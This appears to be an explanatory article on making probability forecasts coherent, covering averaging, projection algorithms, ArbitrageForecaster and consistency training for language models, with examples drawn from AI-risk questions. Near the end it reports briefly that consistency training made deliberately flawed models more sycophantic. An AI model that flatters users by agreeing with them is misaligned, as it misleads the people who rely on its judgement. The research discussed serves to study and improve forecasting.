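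When several forecasts of the same event differ, correcting them to the single probability closest by logarithmic distance gives the geometric mean of their odds. Swapping the stated and corrected probabilities in the distance formula gives the ordinary mean of the probabilities instead. The dispute over how to average forecasts of AI catastrophe is therefore also about which distance to use.

### Many judges who answer different questions

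The linked forecasts in a real collection usually come from different people, few of whom answered everything. Averaging the answers to each question can then produce a contradiction even if nobody contradicted themselves. Here is an example from Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, with the nearest coherent set added:

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Nearest coherent set |
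|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 75% | 60% | – | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Event B | 20% | – | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Both | – | 40% | 0% | 20% | 15% |

Each of the three judges is coherent, but their average forecasts make "both" more likely than event B. The psychologist Daniel Osherson and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi proposed a remedy called the coherent approximation principle, which pools everyone's forecasts and finds the coherent set with the smallest total squared distance from them. Here that set gives B and "both" the same probability, 15%, which is the average of the four forecasts for them.

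When every judge is coherent and answers every question, the result is the ordinary average. Judges can skip questions they know nothing about, which suits AI, where a security specialist may have no view on unemployment. But questions that many judges answer affect the result more than questions that few answer. If 200 people forecast an AI break-in and five forecast the theft of weights, the correction will mostly change the theft forecast, even though the five may be better informed.

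Finding the nearest coherent probabilities for a large pool of forecasts is as hard as the general coherence problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Osherson and Vardi used simulated annealing, a search method based on random changes, and needed hours for a panel of moderate size. Predd and colleagues divide the questions into small overlapping groups, such as an event and its complement, or two events and their combination. They adjust one group at a time to its nearest coherent values, ignoring the rest, and cycle through the groups until the probabilities settle.

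Suppose someone gives an AI escape a 40% chance before 2028, 30% before 2029 and 20% before 2030. The groups are the two pairs of neighbouring deadlines:

| | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| After correcting 2028 and 2029 | 35% | 35% | 20% |
| After correcting 2029 and 2030 | 35% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| After a second round | 31.25% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
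| After a third round | 30.3% | 29.8% | 29.8% |

Each correction disturbs the previous one, but by less each time, and the probabilities approach 30% for all three deadlines. No step can raise the total squared error, whatever the outcome, so stopping early never leaves that error higher than it was at the start. The largest test, with 1,598 different events, took about ten seconds on an old 1 GHz computer.

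This faster method can leave every group coherent while the whole set isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives three events 50% each and says that no two of them can happen together. Each pair passes the check, since 50% for each event and 0% for both are consistent. But the probabilities of three events that exclude one another can't add up to 150%. Checking a larger group that contains all three would reveal the contradiction. Also, when the rules are inequalities, the method may produce a coherent set that isn't quite the nearest one.

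### Results from five panels

Predd and colleagues tried the method on forecasts that other researchers had collected. Business students at Rice University judged share prices in 2000, and Rice students judged economic indicators in 2001. Basketball enthusiasts forecast two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners answered questions about house prices and pollution. Each person judged 10 simple events and 24 combinations, such as "A and B" or "A or not B".

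The table gives the average judge's Brier score, where lower is better. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced each judge's forecasts with the panel's combined forecasts for the same events.

| Panel | Judges | Original | Each judge corrected alone | Ordinary average | Coherent aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
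| Basketball, game 1 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, game 2 | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston homeowners | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Correcting each judge separately reduced the error by 9–19%, compared with 1–3% in the four-question example, presumably because people contradict themselves a great deal when they judge 24 combinations. The coherent aggregate had an error 3–14% lower than the ordinary average, so averaging produced most of the benefit of pooling, except in the share panel.

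The dominance theorem guarantees that coherence improves the total squared error, so the direction of these changes was expected. To see whether the judges' forecasts had become more informative, Predd and colleagues also measured "slope", the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't. The theorem does not guarantee a higher slope, but correcting judges one at a time raised it in all five panels, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for shares and from 0.129 to 0.210 for the homeowners. The increase in slope is better evidence than the Brier scores that the corrections recovered something the judges knew.

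Pooling did little to improve slope, which measures how well forecasts separate true events from false ones. In four panels, the aggregate had a lower slope than the separately corrected forecasts. Averaging moves forecasts towards the middle, which reduces large squared errors but does not improve this separation. In earlier tests, Osherson and Vardi had found that aggregation improved on individual correction in both slope and squared error.

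We might expect smaller gains for AI forecasts, because good forecasters have less to gain. The judges in two of the panels scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything, and they were still slightly worse after individual correction. The scores also cover all 34 events together, so we can't tell whether the forecasts for the ten simple events improved or whether nearly all the gain came from badly judged combinations.

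### Giving coherent judges more weight

The panel trials weighted every judge equally. If judges who contradict themselves also tend to be less accurate, an aggregate could give them less weight. A simple way is to correct each judge's forecasts separately, measure how far the correction moves them, and give less weight to judges whose forecasts move further.

Suppose one judge gives 80% to unauthorised access and 20% to no unauthorised access. Another gives 50% and 90%, which add up to 140%. With equal weights, the averages are 65% and 55%, and projecting them so that they add up to 100% gives 55% and 45%. If the first judge, whose forecasts are coherent, counts four times as much, the averages are 74% and 34%, and the projection gives 70% and 30%. Changing the weights moves the forecast for unauthorised access by 15 points, far more than most of the corrections discussed so far, so the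 choice of weights needs good evidence.

Andrews and Sarkar found that the more coherent of their 15 language models were usually the more accurate, and Potash found that each model tested made larger errors on the puzzles where it contradicted itself. But Andrews and Sarkar also describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is perfectly coherent, so weighting forecasts by coherence would give theirs the highest possible weight.

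Giving more weight to forecasters whose answers are more coherent can favor people who say little, unless everyone answers the same questions or equally demanding ones. On AI risk, it can also favor a person who has repeated the same confident story for years, who may be more coherent than someone still weighing the evidence.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built an automatic corrector for language models, called ArbitrageForecaster. It works on one question at a time:

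1. It asks the underlying model for the probability of the event.
2. It writes one or more linked questions, such as the opposite of the original.
3. It asks the model those questions separately.
4. It finds the coherent probabilities that a bettor would use to make the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers.
5. It reports the new probability for the original question and discards the others.

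Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite. The second answer implies a 50% chance of the event, so the program averages 60% and 50% in log-odds and reports about 55%. It can then repeat the process with another kind of check, giving the running forecast more weight than each new answer because the forecast already combines several answers.

The corrected forecasts can still contradict one another. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. For the original question, the program averages 50% and 60% and reports 55%. For the first rewording, it writes a rewording of that, averages 60% and 70%, and reports 65%, so the two answers are still 10 percentage points apart.

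This problem is smaller for a question and its opposite, because the opposite of the opposite is nearly the original question. The program therefore compares much the same two answers whichever one someone asks about.

Running the program on its own output brings the answers closer to consistency, but each further level requires many more model calls. Using all ten checks takes 49 calls per question for one level, and each further level multiplies that by 49, so four levels need nearly six million. Paleka and colleagues estimated that with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, one level would cost about 2 cents per question and four would cost about $2,500. They therefore tested only three checks, in a few combinations.

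Correcting for opposites made GPT-4o-mini's forecasts much more consistent on opposites, and each further level of correction increased the improvement. Consistency on rewordings also improved, and a version that corrected for both did well on both. Consistency improved least on the total-probability rule, for which the program asks about a second event and how likely the original event is if the second does or doesn't happen. The researchers had expected correcting with this rule to make forecasts more accurate, because it brings in information that the model might otherwise ignore, but the results were unclear. No version reliably made forecasts more accurate, or more consistent on checks that the program hadn't used.

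### Why the guarantee did not carry over

The dominance theorem holds for both people and language models, but correction improved the accuracy of the human panels and not of GPT-4o-mini. The main difference is in what the researchers scored. Predd and colleagues corrected all of a judge's 34 forecasts together and scored all 34. ArbitrageForecaster corrects a small set of forecasts and keeps only one, but the theorem guarantees improvement only in the set's total score.

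Suppose a model gives 90% to a question and 70% to a rewording, and the event happens. The corrected forecast is 82% for both.

| | Original error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| Rewording | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| Total | 0.100 | 0.064 |

The total falls by more than a third, but the user sees only the first row, where the error has tripled. In other cases the reworded question will get the better answer, and the correction will help the user. If the model answers both versions equally well, the gains should outweigh the losses over many questions. If it answers the program's own questions worse, perhaps because they are longer or clumsier, the correction can lower accuracy on the questions people asked.

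A real gain from correction would be hard to detect. If two answers are 45% and 55% and the true probability is 50%, averaging them reduces the expected squared error of each by 0.0025. But the squared error on any one question rises or falls by about 0.05, depending on the outcome. With the 242 questions that Paleka and colleagues collected from forecasting websites, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.003, which is larger than the gain. The gain would reach two standard errors only with around 1,600 questions. Failing to find a reliable improvement is therefore weak evidence that correction is useless, though it does rule out a large benefit.

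The lack of progress on other checks is easier to explain, because making P(A) and P(not A) add up to 100% doesn't limit the model's answer to "A and B". A model that gave 30% to A and 50% to "A and B" could correct the first number to 35% and still be badly incoherent, since "A and B" can't be more likely than A.

For a small set of AI questions, it is better to correct the forecasts together and publish them all. Asking a model all the questions in one prompt removes nearly all the contradictions and costs much less, but like joint correction, it may not improve accuracy.

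### Training models to be coherent

Correction after the fact has to be repeated for every new set of questions, which wouldn't be necessary if the model were trained to give coherent answers. *Revealed Rationality* proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty in training. A computer generates events with known logical relationships, the model gives each a probability, and training adjusts the model to reduce the profit. Since the profit doesn't depend on outcomes, training can use questions about 2040 as easily as questions about next week.

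*Revealed Rationality* has no experiments, but it reviews several related attempts. Betz and Richardson made language models trained on artificial data more coherent by training them further on their own answers. Kim and colleagues found that language models violate the rule that today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts one expects to give later, and they reduced the violations by fine-tuning (extra training). Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule correctly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. The mixed results in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* came from training on outcomes alone, with no reward for consistency.

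Ordinary training methods have mixed effects. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured a model's confidence by asking a question 16 times and counting how often the answers agreed. They compared two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, with the easier second step, in which the director is already named. A model should be at least as confident about the second step as about the full question, which includes that step. Their main test model, from the Qwen family, was less confident about the second step 31% of the time. Some of these cases may have arisen because agreement between answers is an imperfect measure of belief.

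Matta and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version that had further training on human preferences. The further-trained version's confidence, measured by agreement between its answers, matched its accuracy slightly better overall. But its confidence was no longer higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and its violations of the product rule were 15% larger. Telling a smaller Llama model to think step by step cut violations of that rule by 41% but hardly changed the model's sensitivity to wording. The tests were small, with 200 questions per task. Matta and colleagues suggest fine-tuning directly against such violations, which they describe as unexplored.

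Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models on the relationships between their answers in general, including answers that change to please the user. They describe three methods: allowing only models that meet the consistency rule exactly, adding a penalty for breaking it, or finding the nearest consistent set of answers and training the model towards it. The third method applies the projection from the four-question example during training.

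All three methods can produce bad forecasts if consistency is the only goal. A model that answers 50% to everything satisfies the rules for complements, rewordings, nested events and total probability, and one that answers 100% to everything satisfies the product rule, since 100% × 100% is 100%. Matta and colleagues saw something similar in their tests. When they asked the model to state its confidence in words, it nearly always said it was almost certain, and it appeared to break the product rule much less than when they measured its confidence by the agreement between its answers.

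Using more kinds of check detects these two strategies but not every useless one. A model could treat unrelated events as independent coin tosses, giving 50% to each event, 25% to any two both happening and 75% to at least one of the two happening. Its forecasts would pass every check on those questions without using any information about the events.

A consistency penalty that is too strong can push a model towards answering 50% to every question. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 and an average arbitrage profit of 0.03, and training minimises the Brier score plus λ times the profit, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and no arbitrage profit on pairs of complementary questions. When λ is above about 3.3, this useless strategy has the lower total.

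Pres and colleagues recommend training for consistency alongside the usual goals, or adding it at the end while limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. They cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made deliberately flawed models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. Training a model to behave the same way everywhere can strengthen a flaw it already has.

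Paleka and colleagues suggest using a second model to find training questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself, so that the first can't simply learn to pass a fixed list. Andrews and Sarkar favour rewarding a model for a whole set of linked answers together, which might teach it to take related events into account even when a user asks about only one.

None of these methods provides a reward for accuracy on events like an AI takeover, which have no past outcomes to learn from. Developers would have to train for accuracy on questions that settle soon and for coherence on distant ones, and hope that good judgement on the near-term questions extends to the distant ones.
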